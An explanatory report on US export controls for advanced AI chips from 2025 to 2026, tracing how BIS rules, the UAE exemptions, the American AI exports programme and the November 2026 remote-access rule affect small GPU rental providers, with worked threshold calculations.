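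BIS let "bona fide operators" continue to use, store, service and dispose of their chips "until further notice". In *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports*, Hogan Lovells understood this to include data centres that had received chips without a valid licence. Rosenbaum and Levitt noted that BIS did not define a bona fide operator. It also did not address selling such chips or borrowing against them, both of which General Prohibition 10 covers. A Chinese-owned rental company in Singapore could keep its servers running, but a bank would have had good reason not to accept them as collateral.

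The companies that had supplied the chips got no comparable assurance. BIS referred them to its procedure for voluntarily disclosing violations.

China's Ministry of Commerce accused the United States of abusing export controls, but trade lawyers quoted in *What does Washington's latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?* (Liu, 2026) saw the US guidance as more of a clarification than a new restriction. A BIS spokesperson likewise told Quartz (2026) that the requirements had "been in place since 2023".

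For a provider with no Chinese owners, the statement affected sales but not purchases. If a company in Kuala Lumpur wanted to sell 200 used H100s to a local competitor, it first had to find out who ultimately owned the competitor. If the parent company was in Shenzhen, the seller had to apply for a licence, which BIS would probably refuse.

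## Eighteen months without a replacement, May 2025 to November 2026

For 18 months after announcing the rescission, BIS issued no general rule to replace the AI Diffusion Rule. Providers in Malaysia, India and Poland kept buying H100s and faster chips without a licence throughout. In the Gulf, where the 2023 controls still required licences, the Trump administration negotiated with governments and approved a few named companies. It also set up a programme to promote American AI abroad. In early 2026 it drafted a global licensing rule, but withdrew it eight days after the press first reported on it.

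In July 2026, BIS confirmed in the Federal Register that it was enforcing the worldwide licence requirement only where the 2023 controls had already required a licence. The statement appeared in the preamble to a rule on the United Arab Emirates, and a preamble does not amend a regulation. But it gave providers that needed no licence something more formal than a press release to show their banks.

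### Licences by agreement in the Gulf

The United States and the Emirates agreed on a framework for AI cooperation in May 2025. In November, the Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* announced approvals for G42, of Abu Dhabi, and Humain, a state-backed Saudi company. Each could buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s. Both had to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements", which the department did not specify.

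A GB300 has a TPP of about 60,000, so each approval came to 2.1 billion TPP, or roughly 133,000 H100s. That is more than two and a half times the AI Diffusion Rule's normal cap for a country, and a third more than an NVEU could have installed in one country at the end of 2025.

The Gulf states offered investment in return. According to Tom's Hardware's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules*, licences for Nvidia and Cerebras to supply the Emirates required the country to invest a dollar in American AI infrastructure for every dollar it spent on its own. The article estimated that similar terms elsewhere would double the price of the hardware. This overstates the cost, since an investor in an American data centre owns part of it and may earn a return. But a rental company that has just borrowed about $12 million for 500 H100s would struggle to raise another $12 million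 to invest in American infrastructure.

BIS went further in July 2026 with the rule published as the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026). It moved the Emirates out of group D:4 and into A:5, the group that includes India and Poland. Under the 2023 controls, that move alone would have let every locally owned company in Dubai import H100s without a licence. BIS prevented this by keeping the licence requirement for the Emirates and exempting only the buyers on a new list:

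- agencies of the Emirati government, but not state-owned companies or government contractors;
- G42 and its affiliate Core42;
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries.

BIS also promised to look favourably on licence applications involving MGX, an Emirati investment company. The approvals for G42 and Core42 expire on 6 April 2027 unless BIS decides otherwise. If the two companies have not become American by then, they will have to apply to stay on the list.

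| Buyer in the Emirates | AI Diffusion Rule, if enforced | May 2025 to July 2026 | Since 10 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local provider wanting 500 H100s | No licence under LPP, assuming BIS had corrected its drafting slip | Licence | Licence, unless BIS adds the company to the list |
| G42 | LPP, a licence under the cap or NVEU status | Licence | No licence until April 2027 |
| Microsoft | UVEU status, for a large project | Licence | No licence |

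None of the companies that BIS named was a small provider. The July rule gave small Emirati companies no automatic benefit, while some of their largest competitors stopped needing licences.

A small provider could apply to join the list. *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (Egan, Leiter and colleagues, 2026) advises companies in the Emirates to consider this. The applicant asks BIS for an advisory opinion, and the Secretary of Commerce must decide within 30 days after consulting the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. This is much faster than NVEU approval, which had no deadline, and the rule sets no minimum size. But BIS published no equivalent of the security standards in supplement no. 10, so an applicant can't tell in advance what would be enough. BIS said it would weigh a company's compliance record for the rule's wider licence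 exception. If it judges chip buyers the same way, a start-up will have little record to show.

The list also affects how a provider can finance its machines. Egan and colleagues stressed that the purchaser, the ultimate consignee and every end user must all be on it. A leasing fund's own approval therefore does not exempt the servers it buys for an unlisted operator in Sharjah from the licence requirement.

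Elsewhere in the Gulf, and in Vietnam and Kazakhstan, small providers still depended on suppliers to apply for licences. The October 2024 data-centre programme offered a possible alternative, though its status was unclear. BIS could also withdraw advance approvals. In August 2025, according to its *News and Updates*, it ended validated status for foreign-owned chip plants in China, calling it a "loophole", and gave the companies 120 days to obtain licences. The announcement covered only chip plants, but it gave a company in Hanoi reason to hesitate before spending months on a security application.

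### The American AI exports programme

President Trump ordered the Commerce Department in July 2025 to promote complete packages of American AI. The department invited the first proposals in April 2026 through the International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026). A consortium had to offer five layers: hardware and cloud services, data preparation, AI models, security, and applications. It could receive help with foreign governments, referrals for federal financing, and faster processing of its export licence applications. The department guaranteed none of these, and an approved consortium could still be refused a licence.

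A Malaysian GPU provider could take part but could not lead. The lead company had to be American, with no foreign parent, and nobody in the consortium could come from a "country of concern" such as China or be majority-owned from one. That left a foreign provider with three possible roles:

- It could join as a member and supply a smaller part of the hardware and cloud layer.
- It could install and maintain equipment in its own country as a local partner, usually without being named in the proposal.
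- In exceptional cases, it could be the largest supplier of hardware and cloud services, as a "National Champion Enterprise".

For the last role, the Commerce Secretary had to find that the company's participation served the American national interest. The status applied only in the company's home country, so a Malaysian champion could not have filled the same role in a package for Indonesia. That limit would hardly matter to a provider whose only data centre is outside Kuala Lumpur. Such a provider would have more trouble persuading an American lead company to build a package around it.

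The department presumed that a package met its content requirement if at least 51 per cent of the hardware layer's value was American. Processors made in Taiwan and servers assembled in Mexico could make that share hard to reach, but the department could still approve a package that fell short.

The faster licensing did little for locally owned providers in Malaysia, India or Poland, because they needed no licence. It was more useful in Riyadh or Almaty, where a consortium would have had a reason to apply for a licence to cover a small provider's order, and the lawyers to do it.

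IANS's *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026) reported three times as many applications to the programme as officials had expected, and warnings that the Commerce and State Departments were short of staff. By November the Commerce Department had chosen 33 consortia and renamed the programme American SI Exports, for "super intelligence". Stan's *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (2026) reported that Salesforce, the business-software company, is in one of them.

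A second kind of consortium, called "on-demand", may suit small providers better. According to the Commerce Department's *AI Consortia* page, it forms around one deal and needs only the layers that deal requires. A provider that wanted servers and networking would not have to find partners selling data labelling or hospital software. The Chinese newswire 财联社 reported in *美国启动AI出口计划 邀请企业提交海外销售方案* (2026) that applications for specific export opportunities would open on 30 November 2026.

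*It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (Winter-Levy and Tawil, 2026) urged the administration not to use the programme to approve deals that industry would have made anyway. By that standard, helping a large supplier sell to a state-backed buyer in Riyadh achieves little. Finding a supplier for a 500-GPU company in Almaty would achieve more but take more of the officials' time per chip sold.

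### The draft global rule of March 2026

On 5 March 2026, Alper and Nellis reported for Reuters that officials were considering new worldwide controls on AI chips. The document they had seen sorted buyers by the size of their installations. Even an installation with fewer than 1,000 chips could need a licence. A foreign company that wanted up to 100,000 chips would need its government to give assurances to the United States, and US export control officials might also visit installations of up to 200,000. For 200,000 or more, the United States might require the buyer's country to invest in American AI data centres or give security guarantees.

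Tom's Hardware described the middle range differently. It reported that orders of up to 1,000 GB300s would get an expedited review. Larger orders would need the Commerce Department's permission before the supplier could apply for a licence, along with disclosure of the buyer's business and possibly inspections. Talks between governments would be required only at 200,000 GB300s for one operator in one country.

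The difference would have mattered to a company like the hypothetical Indian provider planning for 15,000 H100s. Those chips have the computing power of about 4,000 GB300s, which puts the provider in the middle range. By Reuters' account, it would have had to wait for the Indian government, as it would have for NVEU status, while by the other account it could have dealt directly with the US government.

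The smallest range invites comparison with LPP. Fudan University published a commentary that read it as a limited exemption for small and medium-sized companies.

| | LPP in the AI Diffusion Rule | Smallest range in the 2026 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | 26.9 million TPP: about 1,700 H100s or 450 GB300s | Up to about 1,000 GB300s: roughly 60 million TPP, or 3,800 H100s |
| Renewal | Every January | None reported |
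| Countries | All except Macau and D:5 | Worldwide, including close allies |
| Permission | None; a certification and notices to BIS | A licence with quick review, or an exemption |
| Use of the chips | No technical limits | For the exemption, monitoring by the exporter and software to stop the chips joining a larger cluster |

The draft's ceiling allowed more than twice as much computing power as one year of LPP. The hypothetical Malaysian provider could have bought all 1,000 of the B200s it wanted under the draft, but only 744 under LPP. However, LPP's allowance would have renewed each year. If the draft's limit applied to an installation as a whole, as Reuters described it, the provider would have exceeded it in the second year.

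The software condition would probably have hurt a rental company more than the limit on quantity. A customer training a large model needs many servers working as one machine, and a provider often adds servers to an existing cluster as the customer grows. Because the software would have kept the chips out of larger clusters, the provider would have had to concentrate on customers that run finished models or train small ones. The exporter, for example Nvidia, would also have had to monitor the chips, and the provider would have had to explain that to customers who expected privacy. LPP required neither the software restriction nor the monitoring.

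The draft would have treated a Dutch provider in Amsterdam much like a Malaysian one in Johor. The Dutch company would have lost the unlimited purchases AIA would have allowed, and a Polish company would no longer have been worse off than a German one. But both the Dutch and Polish companies would have needed permission for chips they were buying freely in March 2026.

The Commerce Department confirmed that it was discussing new rules but denied that it was reviving the AI Diffusion Rule, which it called "burdensome, overreaching, and disastrous". It said it was considering formalising the approach behind its Middle Eastern deals. The denial was fair about the design, since the draft described in press accounts had no country tiers or fixed national caps, and Alper and Nellis noted that it did not cover model weights. It also set conditions on investment, which the January 2025 rule had not.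 For a small provider in Malaysia or Poland, though, the main effect would have been much the same as under that rule, because its supplier would have needed a licence or an exemption for every order.

Saif Khan, the former Biden official, told Reuters that the draft could help stop chips being diverted to China. But he thought its licence requirements were too broad, and that applying them worldwide raised concerns that the administration was more interested in leverage over allies than in security.

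On 13 March, a government website showed that the Commerce Department had withdrawn the draft rule from review by other agencies, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026). The notice gave no reason. An official described the discussions as preliminary.

### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a data-centre company based in Singapore, shows how large a provider could grow in a country where most buyers needed no licence. By C4ADS's count, it imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2022 and 2025. Its purchases and Chinese customers drew the attention of American investigators.

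The US inquiry into Megaspeed began in 2024, according to CNA's *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). In June 2025, officials and local law enforcement made an in-person check of the company in Singapore. Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026) reported that the Justice Department was leading a criminal investigation into possible export control violations. US authorities also said Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025.

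Megaspeed says it cooperated with the inspections and takes export controls seriously. It hired an American law firm to carry out a "comprehensive census" of its GPUs and independently check its compliance (CNA, *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections*, 2026).

The Commerce Department added Megaspeed to the Entity List on 23 November 2026, according to *Trump admin adds Megaspeed to Commerce Department trade blacklist after Nvidia scandal* (Revell, 2026). The official notice, quoted in *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), covers seven companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. Officials cited a "significant risk" that the companies were or would become involved in diverting advanced chips, but did not state that any diversion had happened. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) calls that month's rule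 on remote access the first policy response to the scandal involving Jensen Huang, who has resigned as Nvidia's chief executive.

Renting chips to Chinese customers would not by itself have put Megaspeed in breach of the chip controls, because renting out chips did not count as an export until November 2026. Megaspeed would have breached them if, for example, it bought chips without a licence while it had a Chinese parent, or sent chips on to China. The investigation will have to establish whether it did anything like this.

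The listing still has severe effects. Suppliers now need a licence to send the seven companies anything subject to the EAR, including spare parts and software, and BIS will presume that applications should be denied. A small provider in Kuala Lumpur would also need a licence to sell one of them a used server. These restrictions, which BIS imposed on the basis of risk, come close to banning growth for a company that depends on American hardware.

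Under the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS would have learned earlier about a buyer as large as Megaspeed. Singapore was in Tier 2, so any large order after May 2025 would have required a licence or NVEU status. But investigators were already looking into Megaspeed in 2024, and the rule would not have affected the chips the company already had.

BIS named seven companies individually, perhaps because its rule on affiliates was not in force. That rule, issued in September 2025, automatically extended Entity List restrictions to any company at least 50 per cent owned by listed companies. BIS suspended it that November, and *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension until 10 January 2027. If the rule then returns, a rental company could become restricted because its main investor is listed, even if BIS never names the rental company itself.

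Governments in the region were also pursuing their own cases. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reported charges against a Chinese national over 917 servers that prosecutors allege were smuggled. If each server held eight H100s, the total would be about 7,300 chips, more than four years of one buyer's allowance under LPP.

### Rented chips and the bills in Congress

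Chinese companies may have been getting far more computing power through ordinary leases than through smuggling. Harithas expected ByteDance to lease 628 megawatts of capacity in Malaysia by 2027, enough for about 450,000 H100s, or nine times the AI Diffusion Rule's normal cap for the country. The actual number of chips would be lower, because some of the space would hold ordinary servers and some of the leased capacity might not be filled.

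In January 2026, BIS agreed to consider licences case by case for sales of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China. This could reduce demand for the providers serving this market, because a Chinese company able to install H200s at home would have less reason to rent them in Johor. By March, however, Alper and Nellis reported that American security requirements were holding up the shipments and that China might decide not to buy on those terms.

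Members of Congress proposed laws on both renting and smuggling. The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS require licences when people in countries of concern use controlled chips over the internet, as well as when someone ships them. The House of Representatives passed it in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22 and sent it to the Senate. Providers would lose the certainty they had had since 2009 that renting out a computer is not an export. The effect would depend on the regulations that followed, because the bill does not specify which customers or how much computing power to control.

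The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would address smuggling by requiring advanced chips to have a means of verifying their location before export. Exporters would also have to tell BIS if they learned that chips had gone somewhere unauthorised. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, NVEU applicants had to prove something similar themselves. Under the bill, Nvidia and AMD would do most of the work and could spread the cost over millions of chips. A provider with twelve employees would find this easier than designing its own system, but it should expect questions from its supplier if it moved old servers from Kuala Lumpur to Jakarta.

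## The November 2026 rule: formal repeal and new licences

*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security, repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule. Since 19 November 2026, it has required suppliers to get a licence before shipping any H100s to a locally owned provider in Malaysia, which they could previously do without a licence in any quantity. The rule also requires licences, for the first time, for some of the computing power that foreign data centres rent to Chinese companies.

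The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the rule, but the Treasury Department and the National Security Council apparently wrote it, according to the BIS press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Johnson (2026) reported in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that BIS relied on a 2018 export control law to issue the 132-page rule without prior notice or comment. The rule uses "super intelligence" (SI) where earlier rules used "artificial intelligence" because an executive order changed the government's term.

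### What BIS repealed and what it kept

The worldwide licence requirement had stayed in the regulations for 22 months, although BIS never enforced it. Now that it is gone, a Polish or Indian provider can buy H100s without a licence under the regulations, and its bank no longer has to rely on a press release saying that BIS would not enforce the rule. The repeal also removed the country caps, because they governed how BIS decided applications under that requirement. It removed the control on the weights of closed AI models as well, so a provider renting out 10,000 H100s no longer has to work out whether a customer from Jakarta will use more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train a model.

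Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) adds that BIS removed several licence exceptions but kept the one for manufacturing and storage (ACM). The small-order exception (LPP), the exception for Tier 1 companies (AIA) and the two trusted statuses (NVEU and UVEU) existed only because of the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS said the repeal covered the worldwide licence and the rule's "other regulatory changes", which should include all four.

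The October 2024 programme for approving data centres in advance is older than the AI Diffusion Rule, so the repeal should restore its original version. That version would now admit operators in Malaysia, who had no use for it in 2024. BIS did not mention the programme in its summary of the new rule, so an operator would do well to ask BIS whether the original version applies before working for months on a security plan.

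| Control or programme | Position since 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Worldwide licence, country tiers and caps | Repealed; the older licences for groups D:1, D:4 and D:5 apply again |
| Control on model weights | Repealed |
| LPP, AIA, NVEU and UVEU | Gone, by BIS's description of the repeal |
| October 2024 data-centre programme | Should apply again in its original form |
| ACM | Kept |
| Worldwide foreign direct product rule for advanced chips | Kept |

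The last row matters most to providers in countries such as Poland. BIS extended the foreign direct product rule worldwide in January 2025 and has now kept that change. A foreign-made server in Warsaw therefore remains subject to the EAR even though delivering it requires no licence, so BIS can regulate what its owner does with it afterwards.

ACM is more useful now than when BIS was not enforcing the worldwide licence requirement. Chips going to a packaging plant in Malaysia or a warehouse in Singapore now need a licence unless an exception applies, and ACM covers production and storage. On its 2025 terms, it does not cover chips that a company installs to rent out. A distributor might therefore bring servers into Singapore under ACM but need a licence to deliver them to a GPU provider there.

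BIS also tightened its rule for chip factories and packaging plants. They must presume that an advanced chip from an unapproved designer is an AI chip for data centres, and they now have fewer ways to rebut that presumption, depending on where the designer or its parent is located. This change has little effect on a company that rents out Nvidia's chips.

### The licence for five countries

The new destination licence covers Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. BIS wrote that these countries "present a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The Commerce Secretary can add others after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser, so the licence could later apply to a provider in Manila. BIS also warned that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions, further licence requirements and a lower standing in the export control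 system.

The licence applies to transfers within the five countries as well as to shipments into them. A provider in Kuala Lumpur now needs a licence to sell 200 used H100s to a local competitor, even if it needed none to import them. A bank also needs one to sell servers locally after seizing them from a bankrupt borrower. Operators in Johor also have to check whether they need a licence before they send a server out for repair, as operators in Dubai have had to since 2023.

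BIS exempted chips going to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States, provided the transaction is reported. According to Morrison Foerster, the exporter, reexporter or transferor must report it, which will usually mean the seller. An American cloud company can therefore fill a data centre in Johor with chips without a licence. A small American GPU rental company can do the same, since BIS's summary sets no minimum size. The summary also doesn't mention a limit on quantity or any of the security standards that a UVEU would have had to meet.

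Only American companies get this treatment. A Dutch or Japanese provider, which the AI Diffusion Rule would have put in the top tier, needs a licence in Johor just as a Malaysian one does. A Malaysian provider could qualify by selling itself to an American company. Setting up a Delaware holding company might not be enough, because eligibility depends on where a company has its headquarters, not where it is incorporated.

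A less drastic way to use the exemption may be for an American leasing company to own the servers and a Malaysian provider to run them. Morrison Foerster describes the exemption as covering American ultimate consignees "or end users", so this arrangement could qualify if only one of the two must be American. But when BIS exempted certain buyers in the Emirates in July 2026, every party to the sale had to be on its list, so a careful supplier would want BIS to confirm that this exemption is looser.

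BIS's summary gives only one exemption from the five-country licence, the one for American companies, and none for small quantities. A supplier should therefore assume that a single H100 for a Malaysian-owned company needs a licence, as a single H100 for a company in Riyadh has since 2023. Gaming cards may not need one, because the exception for powerful processors not designed for data centres is older than the AI Diffusion Rule and the repeal would not have abolished it. A provider in Malaysia should check that this exception extends to the five countries before ordering.

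BIS left the standard for judging applications less clear than the licence requirement. Its overview of the rule promised case-by-case review for the new control on data centres but gave no policy for the five countries. One can fairly argue that approval should be the norm, because BIS added these countries to the part of the regulations that contains the older licence for the Gulf, Vietnam and Kazakhstan. That licence also addressed diversion, and BIS presumed approval for buyers without a parent in Macau or a D:5 country. But BIS now calls the risk in the five countries "unacceptable", and it issued the rule during an investigation of Megaspeed, a large Singapore provider. Until BIS has decided some cases, a lender would be rash to assume approval.

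### A Malaysian provider under three sets of rules

LPP would have let a Malaysian provider import about 1,700 H100s a year with a signed certification and some emails. The table compares that with what followed. Each buyer in the table is ordering chips for a site in Malaysia, and none has a Chinese parent or customers.

| Buyer and order | AI Diffusion Rule, if enforced | May 2025 to 18 November 2026 | Since 19 November 2026 |
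|---|---|---|---|
| Local provider, 1,000 H100s a year | No licence, under LPP | No licence | Licence |
| Local provider, 1,000 B200s a year | LPP for 744, licence for 256 | No licence | Licence for all 1,000 |
| Dutch provider, 1,000 H100s a year | No licence, if its group had not used up LPP elsewhere | No licence | Licence |
| Small American provider, 1,000 H100s a year | The same as the Dutch provider | No licence | No licence; report by the seller |
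| American hyperscaler, 50,000 H100s | UVEU status, with at most 7% of its fleet in Malaysia | No licence | No licence; report by the seller |

For a company adding 125 servers a year, the new rule is harsher than the one it repealed. Under LPP, the company could have ordered servers without an official having to approve the sale. Now it has to find a supplier willing to apply for a licence on its behalf, and it cannot promise a customer a delivery date until BIS decides on the application.

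The two rules are closer to equal for a Malaysian company that wants 15,000 H100s. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS would have presumed approval only while room remained under the national cap. The November rule has no published cap, but it gives the company no assurance of approval. The company's largest US competitors also no longer face any limit.

BIS allowed 30 days for qualifying shipments already en route, according to Morrison Foerster. It also gave data centres with existing Chinese customers 90 days to get licences. Johnson wrote that the 90 days applied to companies with pending or ongoing chip sales, but they did not cover buyers waiting for chips. A provider in Jakarta whose servers were still at the factory on 19 November got no extra time, even if it had already leased space for them.

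### Section 744.24 and rented computing power

BIS wrote in 2009 and 2014 that renting out computing power is not an export, and it has not reversed that view. The new section 744.24 of the EAR regulates the chips instead. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre abroad if it knows that the data centre will provide "a significant volume of computing power" (more than 12 million TPP) to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country. The law firm Wiley concludes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* that the older position survives in part but is materially narrower.

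The requirement continues after delivery. Suppose a provider in Warsaw buys 1,000 H100s for Polish customers, loses those customers a year later and rents the machines to a company in Beijing. The change of use counts as a transfer, which requires a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security makes the owner or operator of the data centre, or whoever else makes the transfer, responsible for obtaining it. This applies even if the Warsaw company took no part in the original export, for example because it bought its servers second-hand.

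Small providers may now have to apply for a licence themselves before signing a rental contract. Previously, their suppliers normally dealt with BIS, and a provider that had bought its chips lawfully could rent them out without seeking permission.

The Chinese customer's use of the machines makes little difference under section 744.24, which depends on the volume of computing power. BIS wrote that it was concerned with "training or running" advanced models, so computing power rented to a games studio in Shenzhen counts towards the threshold even if the studio only runs a finished image model. Under BIS's policy statement of May 2025, a rental became a problem when the provider knew that the customer was training models for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence.

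BIS promised to review applications case by case. A Chinese company in Malaysia therefore faces different rules depending on whether it buys or rents the same computing power. If it buys H100s, its supplier needs a licence, and BIS has presumed denial in such cases since 2023. If it rents 1,000 H100s from a Malaysian provider, the provider needs a licence that BIS might grant. It can rent 500 without a licence, provided the data centre has no other customers of this kind.

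The section covers weaker data-centre chips as well as the strictest category, which includes the H100, so a provider could not avoid it by using slower chips. It also rules out the usual argument that a foreign-made server contains too little American content to be covered. Morrison Foerster calls this a "see-through" provision, because a covered American chip stays covered inside a foreign server.

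The licence requirement also applies to American companies. Microsoft can import chips into Johor without a licence, but it needs one to provide more than 12 million TPP from there to ByteDance, unless the work falls under the exemption for recommender systems. A data centre inside the United States appears to face fewer restrictions, since section 744.24 covers exports, reexports and transfers abroad, so some of the Chinese customers that providers in Malaysia turn away could rent there instead.

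The rule covers data centres "wherever located", and whether it applies depends on where their customers come from. Johnson misreads it as applying to data centres located in arms-embargoed countries.

### Counting to 12 million

In chips, the threshold comes to:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

12,000,000 ÷ 36,000 ≈ 330 B200s

A data centre can provide 94 full eight-chip H100 servers or 41 full eight-chip B200 servers before it needs a licence. For Nvidia's GB300, at about 60,000 TPP, the limit is 200 chips. These clusters are small compared with those needed for the training runs that worried BIS in January 2025. At 40 per cent of their peak speed, 760 H100s would need more than ten years to complete 10<sup>26</sup> operations, but they are enough to run a large model for many users or to adapt an existing one.

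A provider with fewer than 760 H100s in all its linked data centres cannot pass the threshold on its own, whoever its customers are. A company with 1,050 H100s would have to rent nearly three-quarters of them to Chinese and other D:5 customers before it needed a licence. The threshold is a fixed amount of computing power, so this leeway shrinks each time a provider buys faster chips.

Providers may have to add together linked data centres, meaning those whose networks let them share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. A hall in Johor and another in Kuala Lumpur that run as one cloud would presumably count as one. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators consider separating the machines that serve D:5 customers from the rest. A small provider may find that expensive, because it could no longer move jobs to whichever site has idle machines.

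BIS's wording leaves some doubt about whether the threshold applies to each customer in a data centre or to all of them combined. One passage refers to computing power for "an entity" from a D:5 country, which could mean that each customer has its own 12 million TPP threshold. The summary refers to volumes supplied to "companies", and Morrison Foerster describes an aggregate across such companies. The aggregate reading fits the rule's purpose better, since a Chinese group could otherwise divide one large rental among three subsidiaries. A provider that relied on the per-customer reading would be taking a considerable risk.

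A customer's access is also harder to measure on a shared cloud. If a customer from Beijing uses 200 H100s on an average day but can call on any of 2,000, it is unclear whether the customer has access to 3.2 million TPP or 31.6 million. A contract for a fixed block of servers, which many small providers already use, gives the provider a number it can defend.

### A provider with four Chinese customers

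A hypothetical provider has 250 H100 servers, split between Johor and Kuala Lumpur. Four of its customers have parent companies in mainland China or Hong Kong, which US export law treats as part of China.

| Customer | Work | Servers | TPP | Counts towards the threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore subsidiary of a Hangzhou retailer | Recommending products to shoppers | 64 | 8.1 million | No, if the work qualifies as a commercial recommender system |
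| Beijing software company | Training a chatbot | 40 | 5.1 million | Yes |
| Shenzhen games studio | Running an image model | 30 | 3.8 million | Yes |
| Hong Kong film company | Visual effects | 28 | 3.5 million | Yes |

The last three customers rent 98 servers with a combined TPP of 12.4 million. None comes near the threshold alone, but together they exceed it, so the provider needs a licence on the aggregate reading. It could avoid needing one by taking back four servers, which would lower the total to 11.9 million.

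The provider could also keep the Beijing company in Johor and the other two in Kuala Lumpur. The sites would then provide 5.1 million and 7.3 million TPP, and neither would need a licence as long as the provider did not link them. If it ran them as one cloud, the total would be 12.4 million again.

Now suppose the retailer's subsidiary finishes its shopping model and starts training a chatbot on the same 64 servers. Those servers now count towards the total, which rises to 20.5 million TPP. The provider needs a licence because the use has changed, even though no servers have moved and it has signed no new contract.

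Exceeding the threshold could also hold up purchases for other customers. BIS's wording applies the licence requirement to all chips going to a data centre that supplies D:5 companies above the threshold, not only to the chips those companies will use. A server meant for a hospital in Johor would need a licence under section 744.24 if the same data centre served the three Chinese customers in full. The supplier needs a licence in Malaysia anyway, but in Warsaw, where it otherwise would not, providing Chinese customers with four servers too many could mean it needs a licence for every later delivery to that site.

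If the three customers wanted 98 B200 servers instead, their combined TPP would rise to 28.2 million, and the provider could supply only 41 of those servers without a licence.

### The 90 days for existing customers

A data centre that was already supplying more than 12 million TPP to D:5 companies before 19 November has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if it wants to continue. BIS warned that data centres without a licence would "face future export restrictions". This is a serious threat to a rental company even without a fine, because the company cannot grow or replace broken machines if nobody may ship to it.

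The hypothetical provider therefore has until mid-February to obtain a licence, reduce its rentals or lose a customer. It must have the licence by then, and the review may not finish in time, because four-department reviews of chip buyers have tended to be slow. The safest plan is to negotiate the return of four servers now, while the application is pending.

Applying for a licence carries a risk, because a provider that describes its past rentals gives BIS evidence about them. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS made "significant but contestable assertions" in the rule about whether earlier data-centre projects for Chinese customers were legal. BIS calls section 744.24 a "logical extension of existing controls", while Wiley reads the old opinions as having left data centres free to provide remote access to places where shipping the chips themselves would have required a licence. In the ordinary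 case Wiley has the stronger argument, since BIS had told the industry for 17 years that renting was not an export. If there is any doubt about how a provider got its chips, it needs a lawyer before it applies.

### What a provider has to find out

The Bureau of Industry and Security expects data centres and chip exporters to investigate their customers thoroughly, including whether anyone in Macau or a D:5 country owns or controls them, even through other companies. This inquiry is wider than the licence requirement, which depends on the location of a customer's headquarters or ultimate parent. A Singapore start-up with a 10 per cent investor from Shanghai would not normally count towards the 12 million, but the provider still has to learn about the investor in case that investor controls the start-up.

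Companies in D:5 countries can also get access through resellers. If a Malaysian provider rents 100 servers to a Singapore reseller whose customers are in Beijing, it may be supplying D:5 companies without dealing with them directly. The provider would need a contract that requires the reseller to disclose its customers, or at least to cap the share from D:5 countries. Resellers guard their customer lists closely, and a provider with twelve employees may not have the bargaining power to get such a contract.

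The exemption for commercial recommender systems requires knowing what the chips are used for. BIS exempted these systems, "such as those used by online retailers or social media companies", because it did not think they posed the same threat to national security. This could preserve a large business, since companies like ByteDance depend on recommendations. But the same H100 can rank videos or train a chatbot, and a provider that rents out whole servers generally cannot see which it is doing.

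A written promise from the customer and a right to end the contract if the use changes would both help, but neither protects a provider that ignores other evidence. For example, if a customer rents only "recommender" servers but announces a new language model, the provider has reason to ask how the servers are being used.

### Responses to the rule

Law firms have concentrated on the parts of section 744.24 that are hardest to apply. Morrison Foerster suggests that companies consider commenting on the 12 million threshold and the method of adding up linked sites. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027, a month before the grace period for existing services ends. Small overseas providers seem to have sent few comments on the AI Diffusion Rule. They have more reason to comment this time, because the new rule is already in force and has no LPP for providers in the five countries.

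Malaysia's government has mostly promised to cooperate while asking what the rule means. AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) reported that Trade Minister Johari Abdul Ghani said on 18 November that data-centre operators should comply. The country has attracted nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021. The Star's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports* (2026) reported that Johari asked Washington to clarify the licensing requirements and how they apply to data centres that serve third parties. Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026) reported that 117 data-centre projects had been approved, and the ministry planned to notify them once the United States officially communicated its requirements.

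The rule had legal effect without any such notice, so an operator that waited for a letter from Kuala Lumpur would have used up some of its 90 days. The Star's *Clearer US chip rules sought* (2026) reported a call for clearer guidance and support for companies that now have to deal with the licences. This would most help companies without an export lawyer.

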